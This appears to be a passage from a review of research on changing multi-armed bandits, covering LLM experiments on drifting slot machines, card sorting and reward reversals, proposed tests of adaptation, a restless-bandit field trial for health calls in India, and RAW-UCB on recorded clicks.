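A negative bonus can mean that a player doesn't account for its information being out of date, rather than that it avoids the unknown. The same method gives UCB a bonus of −10, even though UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty by design. This is probably because UCB and the Kalman filter measure uncertainty differently. UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so it treats a machine that it tried 20 times long ago as well known, while the filter assumes that payoffs drift and treats the same machine as uncertain.

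The human figure also depends on whether the model includes a term for repetition. When Zhang and colleagues left that term out, the average bonus for people fell to 0.16, about the size of its margin of error.

The models did better when payoffs were fixed. In ten-round games with two machines, R1 had a bonus of 3.6 and o3-mini, at its higher reasoning setting, had a bonus of 2.6, compared with 1.1 for people. In 300-round games with the same two fixed machines, models that reasoned extensively had regret close to UCB's. Long games and uncertain options therefore do not by themselves explain the models' difficulty with the drifting task, although that task also had more machines.

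### How often models look back

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) looked more closely at whether models return to an arm they have left. They tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two arms with fixed payoffs, in 200 games of 100 trials per condition. The models had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out any reasoning.

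When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of trials at the least random output setting. After an unrewarded trial, GPT-4.1 switched 10% of the time, DeepSeek 2% and Gemini 1%. They almost never switched after a reward.

Wang and colleagues describe this as rigid, but it did little harm in their task. Gemini earned 74.2 rewards per game, and always choosing the better arm would earn 75 on average. It would do more harm if the other arm could improve, because the current arm's rewards would not show the improvement. At the measured rates, GPT-4.1 would try the other arm about once in 40 trials, DeepSeek once in 200 and Gemini once in 400.

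Making a model's output more random does not make it good at monitoring, which means returning to an arm because the information about it is old. At the most random setting, Gemini switched arms after 51% of failures but also after 32% of rewards. It chose the better arm in only 65% of trials and earned 50 rewards.

### Sorting cards when the rule changes

Models do much better when a rule changes and every answer is marked right or wrong. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. On each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by color, shape or number, without being told which attribute counts. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without notice.

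GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than 120 people did. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. People mostly made errors unrelated to the previous rule, while the four stronger models made more errors by applying a rule after it had changed. (For GPT-4o, the average difference between the two kinds of error was negligible.)

Even a player who tracks the rule perfectly makes some errors by following an outdated one. Suppose each card shares only one attribute with the item, and a player keeps a rule until it fails and then tries another. After each change, her first answer follows the old rule and is wrong. Two rules remain, and she picks the wrong one half the time. She therefore makes an average of one outdated-rule error and half an error of the other kind per change. The models' pattern of errors may thus show only that they made few random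 mistakes.

A fitted learning model supports this reading. In it, a player divides her attention among the three rules and, after a wrong answer, shifts a share $p$ of that attention to the rules the answer hasn't eliminated. Li and colleagues estimate an average $p$ of 0.92 for people and between 0.95 and nearly 1 for the five models. By this measure, the five models dropped failed rules at least as readily as people did.

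The card task differs from the drifting slot machines in several ways, each of which could explain the better results. The instructions warned players that the rule would change and told them to adjust after errors. The feedback had no noise, and each model had to give a brief reason before choosing. To tell which difference matters most, an experimenter could add a warning about drift to the slot-machine prompt and change nothing else.

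### Predicting a switch without making one

A model can predict how people respond to change and still respond badly when it makes its own choices. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 model on human choices from 160 experiments. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur on two arms that gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, with the probabilities swapped after trial 50 of 100.

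Centaur predicted the next choice in recorded games better than the original Llama model did. But when it played 32 games on its own, its response to the reversal was weak and varied a lot. In some games, it chose the first arm almost throughout. In others, it moved between the arms as if at random. Llama reversed its choices more convincingly.

A rule can predict people's choices well and still earn few rewards, because people usually repeat their last choice. If someone switches arms once in 100 trials, a rule that always predicts a repeat is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. A player who followed that rule would never switch, so in the last 50 trials she would earn 10 rewards on average, while a player who had moved to the better arm would earn 40.

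A simulated learner, not people, played the recorded games in this test. It moves its estimate of an arm's value halfway toward each new reward and chooses by softmax. The result shows that Centaur adapts less than this simple learning rule, but it doesn't directly measure the gap between Centaur and people.

Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with human data on two other tasks. In the first, people chose between two arms after four forced trials, with either one or six free choices left. People explored more when they had six choices left, because they could still use what they learned. Centaur did not explore more in that case, even though its training had included the task. The second task was card sorting, which its training had not included. Centaur kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones considerably more often than people did.

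### What would count as adapting

A high total reward doesn't prove that an agent adapts. Suppose payoffs change after round 50 of 100. One agent loses 10 points per round for ten rounds after the change and then recovers completely, while another loses 1 point in every round and never responds to the change. Both lose 100 points. Run and Ding therefore recommend reporting performance before the change, the drop just after it, the time to recovery, and whether the agent uses old experience when old conditions return.

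They also propose a test that changes only the model's context, meaning the history and other information in its prompt. If $\pi(\cdot\mid o,C)$ gives the model's choice probabilities for observation $o$ and context $C$, the test measures

$$\Delta=D\left(\pi(\cdot\mid o,C)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o,C')\right),$$

where $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A large $\Delta$ shows that the model responds to its context. To count as adaptation, the response must also earn more reward when the context contains better evidence about present conditions.

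For a changing bandit, the two contexts could contain the same rewards in a different order. Suppose arm B always paid 50 points in both contexts. In the first, arm A paid 80 on its first ten pulls and 20 on its next ten. In the second, A paid 20 first and 80 later. A's average is 50 in both, so a model that averages all rewards treats the contexts alike. If payoffs change rarely, a model that tracks changes will choose B after the first context and A after the second.

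Run and Ding count an item in the context as valid if it improves the current decision, however old it is. If A alternates between 80 and 20 every ten pulls, the right choices in this example are the opposite, because A is about to change again. The experimenter must therefore give the model enough information to tell whether a change will last.

A failed test also doesn't show which part of a system is at fault. Many agents use a separate program to select or summarize past events for the model, and that program may leave out the evidence of a change. Such an omission can't explain the results on the drifting slot machines, because Zhang and colleagues put the full history of choices and rewards into every prompt.

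None of the four experiments above measured all of these things. The models in their main tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. More reasoning alone reduced Gemini-2.0-flash's regret on the drifting machines by 59%, so results for one model or setting may not carry over to another.

### Failing to track or hedging

An agent that stays with an old choice after a change may not have detected the change. It may also be waiting for better evidence, or staying because it would lose the old option by switching. These reasons can produce the same choices for a while.

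Waiting for evidence is sensible for only a short time in the reversal task. The arm that is better at first fails three times in a row with probability 0.008 before the reversal and 0.51 after it. A player who stays with that arm through a few failures may be allowing for bad luck, but in some games Centaur stayed with it for all 50 remaining trials, despite strong evidence of the reversal.

The need to keep options available can't explain the choice either, because in all four experiments every arm or sorting rule stayed available however long the player ignored it. The only reason to choose an inferior arm was to learn about it. A model that returned to the other arms may have been monitoring them or choosing at random.

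A written explanation can help separate these. In one game with fixed payoffs, Gemini had averaged −7 points on one machine and −5.67 on the other. It wrote that it would try the worse-looking machine again to get a better estimate, because it had played that machine less. This is a reason to explore, but a model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice.

A more direct test would adapt Navarro and colleagues' game, in which an option vanishes if the player makes 15 choices without visiting it. The experimenter could give a model the same history with and without a statement that neglected options vanish. A model that preserves options should visit a spare option more often when given the statement, while one that has merely failed to track would choose the same way in both cases.

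Varying the number of remaining choices also tests whether a model hedges well. In the earlier example, where the spare option was 20 points worse than the current one, a visit was worthwhile only if more than about 28 choices remained. A model that hedges well should visit the spare with 60 choices left and let it vanish with 10 left. If it visits in both cases, it may be keeping the option open for its own sake, as some people seem to do.

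### Calls to mothers in India

Field trials measure how much a policy gains when the arms are real people. A nonprofit in India sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and health workers have time to phone only a few of them. This problem can be modeled as a restless bandit in which each woman is an arm.

Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, used Whittle's index to choose which women to call. The index depends on the probabilities that a woman will start or stop listening, with and without a call. The program had too little data to estimate these probabilities for each woman separately, so Mate and colleagues used past records to group similar women.

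The study followed 23,003 women for seven weeks and compared the index policy with calling women in turn and with making no such calls. The index policy reduced drops in engagement by about 30%. The group called in turn helps to separate the benefit of choosing whom to call from the benefit of calling anyone.

The trial provides less evidence about why the index policy worked. The automated messages already show who is listening, so health workers don't need to call a woman to learn her state. A call may get her to start listening again at once, or it may keep her from stopping in later weeks. In the second case, the policy preserves an option, much as the mechanic does by servicing a machine that still works.

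To separate these benefits, a trial would need a group in which a greedy policy chose whom to call. This policy would use the same estimated probabilities but pick the women whose engagement a call would raise most in the following week. If the index policy kept more women listening over the whole period, the difference would measure the value of planning beyond that week. Groups that are called in turn or not called at all don't provide this comparison.

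### Replaying recorded clicks

Testing a policy on recorded data is cheaper than running a field trial and doesn't expose anyone to the policy's mistakes. Seznec and colleagues tested RAW-UCB on recorded clicks from Yahoo's front page, where articles lose their appeal as they age. They report that RAW-UCB gave the most consistent results of the algorithms they compared, both on this data and in simulations of rested arms.

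Computation also matters for a busy website. RAW-UCB averages each arm's rewards over every possible window, so after a million rounds it has about a million averages to compare. A faster version from Seznec and colleagues keeps only about 20 windows per arm at that point, but the main term of its regret bound for drifting payoffs is about twice as large.

RAW-UCB relies on payoffs never rising, so it doesn't suit arms that recover after a break. Seznec and colleagues cite work by Warlop and colleagues on this kind of recovery, which required a more general decision process than a rested bandit.

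Recorded clicks are also a limited test of hedging. The visitors have already acted, so the tested policy can't bore them, win them back or drive them away. Its choices affect what it learns from the record but not what it can earn later. Such a test can therefore reward tracking and monitoring, but not keeping an option open.
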